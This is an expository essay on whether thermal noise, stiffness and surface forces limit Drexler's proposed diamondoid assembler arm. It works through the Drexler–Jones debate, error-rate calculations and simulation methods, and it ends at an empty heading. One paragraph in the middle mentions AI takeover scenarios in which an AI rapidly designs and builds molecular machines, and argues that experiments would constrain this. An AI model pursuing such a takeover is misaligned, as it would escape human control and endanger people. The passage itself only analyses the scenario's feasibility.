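# Thermal noise, stiffness and surface forces as limits on building with single atoms

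## What positional assembly is and why heat makes it difficult

Positional assembly means building an object by moving each molecular part to a chosen place, instead of letting the parts find their places by diffusion. In ordinary chemistry, molecules mixed in solution drift and collide at random, and react wherever their shapes and charges allow. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (1997) likened this to putting electronic components in a bag, shaking it and pulling out a finished radio. Random mixing works in chemistry because molecules with matching shapes and charge patterns stick to each other selectively. Parts that stick to everything clump into blobs. The article proposed holding each of these parts in the right position and orientation until it touches its neighbour and bonds.

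The idea comes chiefly from K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer. In *Molecular engineering* (1981), he argued that the ability to design proteins would lead to machinery that positions reactive groups to atomic precision. He developed the proposal in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and then in *Nanosystems* (1992), a book his supporters and critics have argued over ever since. The chemistry is called mechanosynthesis, which means chemical synthesis in which mechanical positioning determines which bond forms or breaks. A machine that does this is called an assembler. In *Drexler Smalley Debate*, a 2003 exchange of open letters with the chemist Richard Smalley, Drexler defined an assembler as a device that guides chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision.

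### A molecular arm and its tools

The easiest such machine to picture is a robotic arm that Drexler designed but nobody has built, a telescoping column about 100 nanometres tall with some four million atoms, by the count in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. (A nanometre is a billionth of a metre; neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond sit about 0.15 nanometres apart.) The arm would be made of diamondoid, a stiff, densely bonded, diamond-like material that is mostly carbon, with hydrogen and sometimes a little nitrogen, oxygen or silicon. It would work in a vacuum or an inert gas, because the molecules it handles would react with air or water. Its joints would run dry, since a lubricant molecule would act like grit at this scale.

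The arm carries a molecular tool at its tip, a molecule that holds, donates or removes an atom or small group. MIT Technology Review described how such tools would extend a diamond surface. A layer of hydrogen atoms covers the surface and keeps it inert. The arm lowers a tool that ends in a carbon atom with one unused bond. This carbon binds hydrogen so strongly that it pulls a chosen hydrogen atom off the surface. A fresh tool removes the hydrogen next to it, leaving two surface carbons ready to react. The arm then lowers another tool, which holds a pair of carbon atoms by bonds to oxygen. The pair bonds to the surface, the bonds to oxygen break, and the tool comes away empty. Other tools would insert single carbon atoms or put hydrogen back wherever the surface should be inert again.

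Positional assembly depends on hitting the right atom. Neighbouring hydrogen atoms on a diamond surface sit about a quarter of a nanometre apart, so a tip that strays by more than half that distance is closer to the wrong one. Such errors must also be very rare. According to the same article, a machine with hundreds of millions or billions of atoms, none out of place, requires an error rate (the share of assembly operations that give the wrong product) below one in a billion. Chemists are pleased with a reaction that turns 99 percent of its ingredients into the desired product, an error rate of one in a hundred. Ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machines, make perhaps one error in 10,000. DNA copying reaches about one in a billion, but only with extensive proofreading, and an assembler that checked and repaired its own work could presumably tolerate more errors too.

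### Thermal energy, springs and size

Every atom above absolute zero moves. The scale of this motion is the thermal energy kT, which is Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature, or about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Each mode of motion in an object, or separate way it can stretch, bend or slide, carries about that much random energy. This is negligible for anything a person can hold. It would lift a one-milligram grain of sand by less than the width of a proton. Breaking a carbon-carbon bond takes well over a hundred times as much energy, so a carbon pair that has reached its proper site stays there. Heat causes problems earlier, while the tip is still moving to the site.

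How much harm thermal motion does depends on whether anything holds the object in place. A tool that drifted freely would be no use for precise work. For example, a sphere 100 nanometres across, suspended in water, wanders because water molecules strike it unevenly from all sides. This is Brownian motion. Nothing pulls the sphere back, so its typical distance from the starting point grows without limit, as the square root of the time elapsed. By the standard diffusion formula, it strays about three micrometres along any one line in a second, which is thirty times its own width, and twice as far in four seconds.

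If the sphere is attached to a wall by a spring, the kicks continue, but the spring pushes the sphere back harder the farther it moves, so it jitters around a fixed point. Its root-mean-square distance from that point, called the positional uncertainty, settles at a constant value that depends only on the temperature and the spring's stiffness. Along any one direction, the square of the positional uncertainty is kT divided by the stiffness. Pumping out the water ends its collisions with the sphere but does not change the positional uncertainty, because the wall and the spring are still warm and their vibrating atoms pass the same average energy to the sphere. A vacuum therefore does not remove thermal noise, the random vibration of any part above absolute zero.

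The limit on the jitter is statistical. Along a given line, the sphere's displacement exceeds its root-mean-square value about a third of the time, and exceeds six times that value about two times in a billion. An assembler's error rate depends on those rare large displacements, so a typical error slightly smaller than an atom is far too large.

Stiffness is the force needed per unit of displacement, in newtons per metre (N/m). A part with a stiffness of 10 N/m moves one nanometre when pushed with a force of ten billionths of a newton. Drexler's arm stands on a base and resists bending, so its tip behaves like a sphere on a spring, though the arm may be much less stiff sideways than lengthwise.

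Shrinking a machine makes precise positioning harder. For a bar of a given shape and material, stiffness falls in proportion to length, while thermal energy stays the same. A bar a million times smaller is a million times less stiff, and its end jitters a thousand times farther. The acceptable error also shrinks, to a fraction of an atom's width.

Surfaces also matter more as objects shrink, because volume falls with the cube of length and surface area only with the square. In a diamond cube one centimetre wide, roughly one atom in twenty million lies on the surface. At ten nanometres, it is about one in twenty. Tseng (2016) explains in *Micro System Design*, a set of university lecture notes, that forces acting on the whole body, such as weight, therefore fall much faster than forces acting at surfaces, such as adhesion. Small parts hold up their own weight very well. In Tseng's example,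 a beam 300 micrometres long deforms, relative to its size, 5,000 times less than one 56 inches long. But small parts are also hard to keep still and hard to separate from each other, so an engineer's everyday sense of what is rigid is a poor guide at this scale.

### Where Drexler and Jones disagree

Drexler's case in *Nanosystems* starts from the part on the spring. He reasoned that stiffness limits how much an anchored part jitters, so a designer can reduce thermal noise by choosing a stiffer material, a thicker shape or a lower temperature. Diamond is about as stiff as materials get. Drexler concluded that a diamondoid arm of sensible proportions could place reactive molecules reliably at room temperature, and he devoted whole chapters to positional uncertainty and to errors and damage.

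His supporters have stated the achievable precision in different ways. MIT Technology Review put it at a small fraction of an atomic diameter. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* claims only a precision of at least about 0.1 nanometres, slightly less than an atom's width, for rigid parts in a vacuum. The difference matters because a root-mean-square error of 0.1 nanometres would carry the tip past the halfway point to a neighbouring hydrogen atom about one time in five. The arm has to be much more precise than that, and calculation is needed to determine whether it can be.

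The physicist Richard Jones made the opposing case in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004). He did not think rigid molecular machinery "fundamentally contradicts any physical laws", but he expected it to fail in practice. Brownian motion would shake the parts too much for the close tolerances that mechanical engineers take for granted, and strong surface forces would make sliding parts stick or rub with excessive friction. Diamondoid machinery also lacks the decades of experience and the huge industry behind silicon technology. Cells make use of thermal motion and stickiness, so designers who copy them work with the physics of the nanoscale, while building in diamond goes "against the grain". Of the routes to advanced nanotechnology that he considered, Jones ranked Drexler's as the least likely to succeed.

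Some of Jones's argument concerned a miniature submarine in the bloodstream, a popular image with illustrators. Drexler objected in a letter, which Jones posted online with his own answer in *The future of nanotechnology; Drexler and Jones exchange letters*. Drexler wrote that the submarine was an artist's fantasy and that ignoring thermal motion in molecular engineering would be like ignoring air in aeronautics. He said *Nanosystems* had dealt with thermal motion, surface forces and friction in detail. Jones agreed that nobody who had read the book could think Drexler unaware of these problems, but objected that Drexler tried to engineer around them. Both men thought the soft, biological route deserved priority in the near term. They disagreed about whether it would ever lead to hard, dry machinery, a question Jones expected experiments to settle.

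Drexler was right that the submarine drifts freely in water and that an arm mounted on a base in a vacuum does not. But Jones had also written that the submarine's internal parts would bend and flex in constant random motion, and that applies to any warm machine, wet or dry. Answering this objection requires numbers for how stiff each part is and how much flexing its job allows. Surface forces are also still present in a vacuum.

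Jones's more considered objections are about what remains unknown. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, he found no obvious errors that would quickly invalidate Drexler's book. But he found plausible estimates that later science might revise, and many vital components that were still "black boxes", with a function but no worked-out mechanism. He expected heat and surface forces to cause the most trouble in ambient conditions, rather than at very low temperatures and in ultra-high vacuum. Elsewhere on the blog, he declined to rule out that such machinery would work in ultra-high vacuum at 3 kelvin, three degrees above absolute zero, but he was more interested in room temperature in water, because medicine happens there. A commenter replied that he had left out the most interesting case, a device that is dry inside and meets water only at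 its outer surface. Drexler's arm is close to that case, at room temperature but in a vacuum, and Jones's and Drexler's positions conflict over whether it would work under those conditions.

The dispute matters for AI risk because in some takeover scenarios an AI designs molecular machines and builds them quickly. These scenarios assume that design is the main obstacle and that a sufficiently capable system would overcome it fast. If stiff parts behave at room temperature much as Drexler calculated, an AI could do much of the work on a computer. But if heat and surface forces keep causing problems that can only be found by experiment, the speed of experiments limits an AI much as it limits everyone else.

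Five kinds of evidence bear on who is right. The easiest to obtain is a calculation of how far a tip will stray at a given temperature and stiffness. An answer of several atomic widths would rule out the proposal, but a small one would show only that heat alone does not forbid the arm, not how to make it. Computer simulation follows the atoms of a particular part as they move, so it can reveal a bearing that buckles or a tool that picks up the wrong atom, provided that the model of the forces is accurate and the fault appears within the very short time simulated. Scanning probe microscopes, which image and move atoms with a fine probe, provide evidence from real bonds. Experiments with them can show that positioning determines the outcome of a reaction, but the instruments are enormous next to Drexler's arm, and many of the experiments take place a few degrees above absolute zero. Friction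 measurements on real surfaces test Jones's worry about sticking, though the surfaces are rarely like those in the designs. Living cells are full of nanoscale machines that work in warm, wet conditions, which proves that molecular machinery is possible. Whether they are also evidence against rigid machinery depends on why evolution produced soft machines, which we cannot infer just from the fact that cells work.

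## Calculations of how stiff a molecular arm must be

Thermal noise is the easiest of the objections to quantify. The formula for how far heat moves the tip of an arm takes only a few lines to derive. Turning that distance into an error rate requires more assumptions, and a whole machine has many parts besides the arm that flex like springs.

### From thermal energy to positional uncertainty

Pushing a spring of stiffness kₛ a distance x from its resting position stores an energy of ½kₛx². (The subscript keeps stiffness apart from Boltzmann's constant, the k in kT.) A theorem of classical physics called equipartition states that heat keeps an average of ½kT in every such store of energy, whatever the object's mass, shape or material. The average of ½kₛx² therefore equals ½kT, and the average of x² equals kT/kₛ. The square root of that average is the positional uncertainty:

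σ = √(kT/kₛ)

A heavy arm swings more slowly than a light one of the same stiffness, but just as far, because σ does not depend on mass. Since σ is proportional to the square root of absolute temperature divided by stiffness, reducing σ to a tenth requires a hundred times the stiffness or a hundredth of the temperature. The table gives σ in nanometres at the temperatures of liquid helium (4 K), liquid nitrogen (77 K) and a warm room (300 K).

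| Stiffness | 4 K | 77 K | 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 N/m | 0.024 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 N/m | 0.0074 | 0.033 | 0.064 |
| 10 N/m | 0.0024 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 100 N/m | 0.0007 | 0.0033 | 0.0064 |

*Nanomedicine, Volume I* gives approximate stiffnesses of 0.1 N/m for the contact between two atoms that touch without bonding, 30 N/m for bending the angle between two covalent bonds, 400 N/m for stretching a bond, and 1,000 N/m for a solid diamondoid block one nanometre on a side. A stiffness of 10 N/m is therefore modest compared with that of a chemical bond, but at room temperature it limits jitter to 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. A part that rests on a single unbonded contact jitters by more than that whole distance.

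The table also shows that cooling lowers the stiffness needed. Holding a tip to 0.02 nanometres takes 10 N/m at room temperature and only 0.13 N/m at 4 K. A room-temperature arm must therefore be seventy-five times as stiff as a probe in liquid helium to hold its tip equally steady.

The formula is classical, and it fails for light atoms on stiff springs. In quantum mechanics an oscillator never comes fully to rest. Even at absolute zero it keeps an energy of ½hf, where h is Planck's constant and f its frequency of vibration, and the movement that goes with this energy is called zero-point motion. The full expression is

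σ² = (hf/2kₛ) × coth(hf/2kT)

where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent. When hf is much smaller than kT, this reduces to the classical kT/kₛ. The two energies are equal at about 6 trillion vibrations a second at 300 K, and at about 80 billion at 4 K.

An arm as large as Drexler's sways only about 5 billion times a second, so the classical formula works for the arm as a whole, even in liquid helium. But it underestimates the jitter of single atoms at that temperature. Cooling cannot remove a carbon atom's zero-point jitter, which on a 10 N/m spring is about 0.011 nanometres, nearly five times the classical value at 4 K. A hydrogen atom on the same spring has a zero-point jitter of 0.02 nanometres, as much as the classical formula gives at room temperature. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* gives a rule of thumb that at body temperature (310 K) the classical value is accurate to within about 10 percent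 as long as σ exceeds about 0.01 nanometres.

### From jitter to error rate

An assembler fails on the rare large displacements, so σ alone does not give its error rate. In thermal equilibrium, the chance of finding the tip at a particular point falls off as exp(−E/kT), where E is the energy needed to hold it there. At a sideways distance r, that energy is ½kₛr². The tip can miss in two sideways directions, left-right and forward-back. If the arm is equally stiff in both, adding up the chances over every point outside a circle of radius r gives

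P = exp(−kₛr²/2kT)

Suppose a miss means that the tip is more than 0.1 nanometres off target. At 300 K, limiting misses to one in a hundred million (10⁻⁸) requires a stiffness of about 15 N/m, and limiting them to one in a million billion (10⁻¹⁵) requires about 29 N/m.

Both targets come from Drexler. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he expected mature systems to reach an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per operation, but thought a minimal assembler could work with 10⁻⁸. That assembler would have about 20 million atoms and perform about 200 operations a second, enough to build an object of its own complexity in about a day. A day's work is about 17 million operations, so at 10⁻⁸ roughly one copy in six would contain a mistake. This is wasteful but tolerable if the copies can be tested and most mistakes are harmless.

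Cutting the error rate from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁵ takes less than twice the stiffness, because the error rate falls exponentially with stiffness. Every additional 1.9 N/m cuts it tenfold. Whether an arm is stiff enough also depends largely on what distance counts as a miss, because the exponent contains the square of that distance. On a hydrogen-covered diamond surface, where the halfway point between neighbours is about 0.125 nanometres away, the two targets need only 10 and 18 N/m. If the chemistry tolerated a miss of only 0.05 nanometres, they would need 61 and 114 N/m.

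The formula also gives only the share of time that the tip spends outside the circle, as if placement happened in an instant, but a real tool stays near the surface for a while. Drexler's arm could perform around a million operations a second, which leaves about a microsecond for each, and its tip swings about 5,000 times in that microsecond. On each swing, the tip could move over the wrong atom and react there. Once a strong bond forms, moving the tip back to the right place doesn't undo it.

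What happens at the wrong atom matters as well. Many reactions have an energy barrier, a hump that the atoms have to get over before the new bond forms. A tip above the wrong site may simply drift back if the barrier there is high. A rough estimate that allows for both time and chemistry is

P ≈ νt × exp(−(½kₛr² + B)/kT)

where t is the length of the contact, B the barrier at the wrong site, and ν the number of attempts per second. Ten trillion attempts a second, about the pace of atomic vibrations, is a pessimistic choice. With a one-microsecond contact and no barrier at all, an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ now takes 42 N/m instead of 29. A barrier of 20 kT, about a seventh of the energy of a carbon-carbon bond, brings the requirement back down to about 25 N/m.

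A designer can therefore improve accuracy by making the arm stiffer or by choosing a reaction with a higher barrier at the wrong site. But the tools for building diamond have to be highly reactive, and highly reactive groups often have low barriers at the wrong site too, so the barrier has to be calculated with quantum chemistry for each tool and each surface. *Nanosystems* doesn't only consider fixed energy surfaces. Its chapter on errors and damage also analyzes placement errors using energy surfaces that change with time, as they do when a tool approaches and leaves.

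### The arm Drexler designed

The arm described earlier, about 100 nanometres long and 30 wide, shows what stiffness a real design might have. The crudest estimate ignores its mechanism and treats it as a solid cylinder of diamond, fixed at one end and pushed sideways at the other. The standard formula for a bending rod gives

kₛ = 3πEr⁴/4L³

where r is now the cylinder's radius, L its length and E its Young's modulus, a measure of how strongly a material resists stretching. For diamond, E is about 1,050 gigapascals (GPa), roughly five times the value for steel. A cylinder with these dimensions comes out at about 125 N/m, with a jitter of 0.006 nanometres at room temperature. No diamond arm of that size and shape can do better, because everything that makes it an arm rather than a rod removes material or adds joints.

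Drexler's own figure was much lower. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* reports that his arm has a stiffness of about 25 N/m and a positional uncertainty of about 0.01 nanometres at body temperature. (It also gives the arm's width as 35 nanometres, which would raise the ceiling for a solid cylinder to about 230 N/m.) A channel 7 nanometres wide carries tools and materials through the middle of the arm to the tip. Material near the axis hardly resists bending, so removing it lowers the stiffness of a solid cylinder by less than one percent. The rest of the mechanism accounts for the difference. A solid diamond cylinder of that size would have about 12 million atoms, three times as many as the arm, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* counts 49 separate parts in the design, including a telescoping section that screws in and out and two pairs of slanted rotary joints. A fifth of the theoretical ceiling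 is a believable figure for such a machine, though nobody has measured one.

Sideways forces also displace the tip. By the same account, a force of one nanonewton, a billionth of a newton, bends the arm by 0.04 nanometres, three times its thermal jitter. Pulling a strongly bonded atom off a surface can take several nanonewtons. A designer can correct for a load that is the same every time by aiming slightly to one side, but can't do this for random motion. The drive moves the arm in finer steps than it needs to. About 700 turns of a drive shaft turn one segment of the arm once, and this can change the segment's length in steps of about 0.001 nanometres, a tenth of the jitter.

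For a stiffness of 25 N/m at 300 K, the snapshot formula gives a probability of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ that the tip strays by more than 0.1 nanometres. This is about eighty times 10⁻¹⁵, but the two figures agree if a miss begins at 0.107 nanometres instead.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that, by Drexler's calculations, the arm might make a molecular fragment react with the chosen end of a carbon-carbon double bond with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵. The two carbon atoms are about 0.134 nanometres apart, so the halfway line is 0.067 nanometres from either one. The arm's tip would be across that line about one time in ten million, so the error rate could be 10⁻¹⁵ only if crossing the line is not enough to cause an error. Moving the tip all the way to the wrong carbon atom would take about 54 kT, which heat supplies so rarely that errors by that route would be negligible. The true error rate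 lies somewhere between these cases and depends on how the reaction begins, so a calculation of the arm's stiffness cannot by itself establish the 10⁻¹⁵ figure.

Folded proteins are much softer, with a Young's modulus of a few gigapascals. A solid cylinder with the arm's dimensions and a modulus of 5 GPa would have a stiffness of 0.6 N/m and a jitter of 0.08 nanometres, and it would be more than 0.1 nanometres off about half the time. This is why Drexler's proposal depends so heavily on diamondoid. A soft machine may still be able to hold atoms precisely, because shape matters as well as material. Making the cylinder a little more than twice as thick at the same length would raise its stiffness to 15 N/m. So would scaling the whole cylinder up about twenty-six times, to a length of some 2.5 micrometres. A short, thick protein can hold a molecule firmly within its own small interior, but it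 is poorly suited to reaching out and positioning one at a distance.

According to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, the stiffness of Drexler's diamond arm, like that of a simple bar, is roughly inversely proportional to its length. The next table applies that rule to his arm at 300 K.

| Length of arm | Stiffness | Positional uncertainty | Share of time more than 0.1 nm off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nm | 25 N/m | 0.013 nm | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
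| 50 nm | 12.5 N/m | 0.018 nm | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 20 nm | 5 N/m | 0.029 nm | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| 10 nm | 2.5 N/m | 0.041 nm | 5 × 10⁻² |

The jitter grows slowly as the arm shrinks. Even the smallest arm in the table has a positional uncertainty well under an atom's width, but its error rate of one operation in twenty is far too high. Halving the length of the 100-nanometre arm makes misses more than three million times as common. At room temperature, an arm with these proportions cannot be much smaller than Drexler's and still work by stiffness alone. An arm twice as long would have a very large margin, but building it would mean placing eight times as many atoms without a fault.

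### Every part in the loop is a spring

The distance between the reactive atom on the tool and the target atom on the workpiece has to stay fixed, and that depends on more than the arm. A chain of parts connects the two atoms: the tool, the arm with its joints, the base, whatever clamps the workpiece, and the workpiece itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* treats this mechanical loop from tool tip to workpiece as something a designer has to watch closely.

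Parts joined end to end all give way under the same force, so their displacements add. The inverse of stiffness, called compliance, therefore adds along the chain:

1/kₛ = 1/k₁ + 1/k₂ + 1/k₃ + …

The whole loop is always less stiff than its most flexible part. Two 25 N/m parts in series, for example, have a combined stiffness of 12.5 N/m. Each part adds kT divided by its stiffness to the loop's mean square thermal displacement.

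The tool is a weak point. A designer can make an arm stiffer by making it larger, but a molecular tool has to remain a particular molecule. The tool that pulls hydrogen off a surface is long and thin, and Drexler estimated its sideways stiffness at only about 6 N/m. Even on a perfectly rigid arm, a tool that flexible would miss its target by more than 0.1 nanometres about once in 1,400 operations. Drexler suggested bracing the tool's base with extra structure, and estimated a stiffness of 65 N/m for one such redesign.

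The base is harder to judge, because the published estimate seems to contain a mistake. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* makes the estimate for a different assembler, a diamond box about 110 nanometres across with walls 10 nanometres thick, one of which supports the positioning mechanism. The book gives this wall a bending stiffness of 7.3 N/m and a thermal jitter of about 0.02 nanometres. But it also calculates that a pressure of three atmospheres, or a force of nearly 4 nanonewtons on the wall, bows it by only 0.004 nanometres. A wall with a stiffness of 7.3 N/m would bow by half a nanometre. The pressure calculation implies a stiffness of roughly 900 N/m, and the textbook formula for a square plate clamped along its edges and pushed at its centre gives about 1,300. The thermal estimate appears to leave out a numerical factor, and the wall is probably much stiffer than its designers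 thought, which strengthens the book's case.

The following table adds up the parts of the loop for the hydrogen tool at 300 K, first with the pessimistic figures and then with the better ones. Both calculations use 30 N/m for the target atom, which is the approximate stiffness for bending a bond sideways.

| Part of the loop | Flexible version | Stiffer version |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 7.3 N/m | 900 N/m |
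| Arm, including joints | 25 N/m | 25 N/m |
| Tool | 6 N/m | 65 N/m |
| Target atom | 30 N/m | 30 N/m |
| **Whole loop** | 2.7 N/m | 11 N/m |
| Positional uncertainty | 0.040 nm | 0.019 nm |
| Share of time more than 0.1 nm off | 1 in 25 | 1 in 700,000 |

The flexible version is useless, even though its arm is as good as Drexler said. The stiffer version is less than half as stiff as its arm alone, and it also fails to reach an error rate of 10⁻⁸. For a hydrogen atom on diamond, zero-point motion spreads the light target atom's position more than the classical formula predicts, which increases misses about twentyfold. But the halfway line is at 0.125 nanometres instead of 0.1, which reduces misses by a larger factor. With both corrections, the snapshot error rate is roughly one in ten million.

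This is close enough to Drexler's minimum that ordinary design changes could close the gap. A larger arm would help only up to a point, because even with a perfectly rigid arm and base, the tool and target together would have a classical stiffness of about 20 N/m. A reaction barrier at the wrong site would help more. Another option is to shorten the loop. *Nanosystems* discusses self-aligning tips for use with more flexible manipulators. If part of the tool rests against the workpiece near the target, the flexibility of the arm and base matters much less. But these remedies add parts and constraints, and each new tool needs its own calculation.

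### Is a precise tip enough?

In his blog post *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, Jones wrote that *Nanosystems* correctly explains how to calculate the effects of thermal noise, and that it shows the uncertainty in the tip's position can be less than an atomic diameter. He considered this necessary for such devices but not obviously sufficient. The rest of the mechanism also needs close tolerances, and Jones suspected that even diamond might not be stiff enough to provide them. He added that simulations of such machines hold parts of the structure fixed, whereas the real supports would wobble as much as the parts they hold.

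The error tables support the first half of this, since an arm whose jitter is a quarter of an atom's width can still miss one time in twenty. The point about mountings is also correct, and the rule for adding compliances shows how large the effect is. If the mounting is as flexible as the arm, the jitter rises by a factor of only 1.4, but the exponent in the error formula halves. The error rate therefore becomes the square root of what it was, rising from 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ to about 3 × 10⁻⁷. A mounting ten times as stiff as the arm raises the error rate about fifteenfold, which one or two extra newtons per metre elsewhere would more or less cancel. Mountings can easily be larger than the parts they hold, and larger mountings are usually stiffer, so correcting a wobbling mount adds size and weight, but the wobble is not evidence that the design is impossible.

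*Nanosystems* has sections on error rates in belt-and-roller mills that process molecules and on thermal errors in the rods of a mechanical computer, so Jones was too harsh in also writing that the book applied these calculations to only one engineering design, the tip of the positioner. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, goes further and holds that the book had already answered Jones's worries about positional uncertainty very rigorously. Rintamaki is a sympathetic reader who was planning mechanosynthesis experiments of his own, but he still called the four-million-atom design "not well understood".

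Those two judgements are compatible. Drexler analysed the arm with what he called a bounded-continuum model, which treats parts as pieces of solid material with definite surfaces and doesn't specify the position of every atom. Such a model can give a good estimate of how the whole arm bends, but it is less informative about whether 49 parts mesh, lock and turn properly while all of them vibrate.

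The shaft that drives the arm's telescoping section is 1.5 nanometres in diameter. If it ran the arm's full length without support, its bending stiffness would be less than a thousandth of a newton per metre, even if its material were as stiff as bulk diamond. Thermal motion would move its free end by more than 2 nanometres, which is more than the shaft's own width. Calculations for the outer column would not reveal this problem. Sleeves every 10 nanometres would limit the movement at the middle of each span to about 0.02 nanometres, but somebody has to design them, and each one adds a surface that can stick or rub.

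Heat would twist a shaft of that length by about two degrees, but this is harmless because the shaft must turn some 700 times to move the segment half a nanometre. Two degrees of twist shifts the segment by a few millionths of a nanometre. A high gear ratio suppresses noise in the drive, provided the gears do not slip a tooth. Thermal noise in an internal part can make a device unworkable, be fixable, or have no practical effect, and it takes a detailed design to tell which.

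### The motor and the logic rods

Jones thinks tolerance may be critical in the electrostatic motor in *Nanosystems*, which *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* describes as a Van de Graaff generator run backwards. A Van de Graaff generator carries electric charge on a moving belt to build up a high voltage, whereas the motor would use a voltage to put charge on a rotor and pull it round. The charge reaches the rotor through a succession of electrical contacts between materials that hold their electrons with different strengths. If metal surfaces touched at this scale, they would stick and the motor would seize, so Drexler's design leaves a small gap between them. Electrons cross the gap by tunnelling, a quantum effect that lets them pass through a barrier they lack the energy to get over.

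Tunnelling current falls exponentially with distance, dropping about tenfold for every additional 0.1 nanometres of gap between typical metals in a vacuum. Jones concluded that the motor needs "exquisite precision in positioning", which thermal noise makes difficult.

The formula for σ implies that a gap held with a stiffness of 10 N/m fluctuates by 0.02 nanometres, which typically raises or lowers the current by a factor of about 1.6. These fluctuations are fast, so they average out if each contact lasts for many vibrations, and the mean current ends up about a tenth higher than it would be without noise. At 1 N/m, the typical factor is more than four and the mean current triples. A single unbonded contact, at 0.1 N/m, would let the gap vary by 0.2 nanometres, and the electrodes would soon touch. But a rotor rests on many such contacts side by side, so their stiffnesses add, and a hundred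 of them provide 10 N/m.

Thermal noise alone therefore does not rule out the motor. A permanent error in the gap would do more damage because it doesn't average out. If the gap were 0.1 nanometres too wide, only a tenth of the current would flow. An error of that size could come from a surface whose atoms settle into an unplanned arrangement, or from the attraction between charged electrodes, which pulls them together against the stiffness of the bearing. Jones noted that Drexler had only outlined the motor, that nobody had specified its materials, and that metal surfaces at this scale might not be stable. The missing details are a more serious objection than the thermal noise, since nobody can calculate the stiffness or the current of a motor with unspecified materials.

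The mechanical computer in *Nanosystems* led to a similar dispute. It would calculate with thin sliding rods. A knob on one rod either blocks a second rod or leaves it free to move, and the second rod's position represents a one or a zero. An error occurs if heat moves a blocked rod far enough to be read as free. In an online exchange, one critic claimed that a rod's typical thermal displacement during a cycle would be about as large as this error threshold, 0.7 nanometres, which would cause constant errors. When a defender questioned the figure, the critic conceded that it was wrong if the mechanism worked as described. Drexler's value, as the critic read it, was about 0.02 nanometres.

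With a threshold of 0.7 nanometres and a jitter of 0.02 nanometres, thermal errors practically never happen. For one reading in 10¹⁵ to go wrong, the jitter would have to be more than four times as large, which corresponds to about a twentieth of the stiffness. Logic rods have far more room for error than a placing arm because their designer chooses how far a rod must travel to count as moved, while the arm has to work with the distance between atoms on a surface, which is set by chemistry.

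The critic kept the larger objection but shifted it from position to energy, arguing that if a rod's motion during switching carries about as much energy as its thermal motion, the design has a serious problem even if the rod stays where it should. The critic also thought that Drexler's figures for noise and energy loss were implausibly close to the limits set by quantum mechanics, and that real losses would be at least a hundred times greater. But the critic agreed that stiffness links the random forces on a rod to its displacement, and did not claim that the rods would fail to stay in place.

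The physics supports that concession. At a given temperature, a part with more friction receives stronger random kicks but also more damping, and the two effects cancel exactly, leaving σ unchanged. Friction still matters because it consumes power and warms the machine. Doubling the absolute temperature, from 300 to 600 K, would raise the jitter by a factor of only 1.4. That increase is trivial for the rods, but it would again raise the error rate of Drexler's arm to its square root. The critic accepted that making everything larger and slower would eventually produce a working computer, but doubted that it could compete with transistors.

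All of these calculations assume that parts behave like springs and return to their original position after being pushed. This is a good assumption for small displacements of a solid column, but it fails for a gear that can slip to the next tooth, a strained part that can snap into another shape, or a surface whose atoms can rearrange, because these may move and not return. Jones therefore asked for simulations of machines with some complexity, run at realistic temperatures, with both the mechanism and its mounting free to shake.

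## Computer simulations of rigid molecular parts

A stiffness calculation cannot predict whether gears will slip, tools will bond to the wrong atom or surfaces will rearrange, so researchers simulate the individual atoms. They mainly use molecular dynamics for systems with many atoms and quantum chemistry for reactions that make or break bonds.

### Molecular dynamics and quantum chemistry

Molecular dynamics treats atoms as small balls that obey Newton's laws. A simulation program gives every atom a position and a random velocity that suits the chosen temperature. A force field, a set of formulas fitted to experiments and to more exact calculations, gives the force on each atom from its neighbours. The program moves all the atoms a tiny distance, calculates the forces again, and repeats. Each step can cover only about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) because hydrogen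 atoms vibrate very fast. Hogg, Moses and Allis (2017) used this method in *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines* to simulate a small diamond rotor that turns inside a diamond housing. Simulating five nanoseconds of the 10,345-atom structure took five million steps and about 44 hours on a desktop computer.

Drexler's arm would take about a microsecond for each placement. That desktop computer would need a year to simulate a microsecond of the rotor's motion and, if the work grows in proportion to the number of atoms, nearly four centuries to do the same for the arm, which has four million atoms. Bigger computers are much faster, but an error rate of one in a hundred million is still too low to measure by simulating placements and counting misses.

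Many force fields also use a fixed list of which atoms are bonded. Bonds can stretch and bend but cannot break or form, so a simulated gear cannot turn into graphite, however unstable it is. Reactive force fields let bonds change, but their formulas are still approximate. Because molecular dynamics is classical, it also gives the fastest vibrations more energy than they have at room temperature. Hogg and colleagues checked whether this affected their findings by repeating their runs with the bonds to hydrogen atoms held at a fixed length, and their main result stayed the same.

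Quantum chemistry calculates how electrons spread around the atomic nuclei. The bonds follow from that, so users don't have to specify which atoms are bonded. The usual version for these problems is density functional theory, which works with the overall density of the electrons instead of tracking each one. In *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III*, Peng, Freitas, Merkle and colleagues (2006) moved atoms as molecular dynamics does but took the forces from density functional theory. They simulated a tool placing carbon on a diamond surface of 200 atoms. This took more than 100,000 processor hours, according to *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200 atom surface*, a news item from the Foresight Institute, an American organisation that promotes nanotechnology. Because the method needs so much computing time, the simulation can include the tool and a patch of surface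 but not the arm, its joints or its base.

### Gears, joints and their mountings

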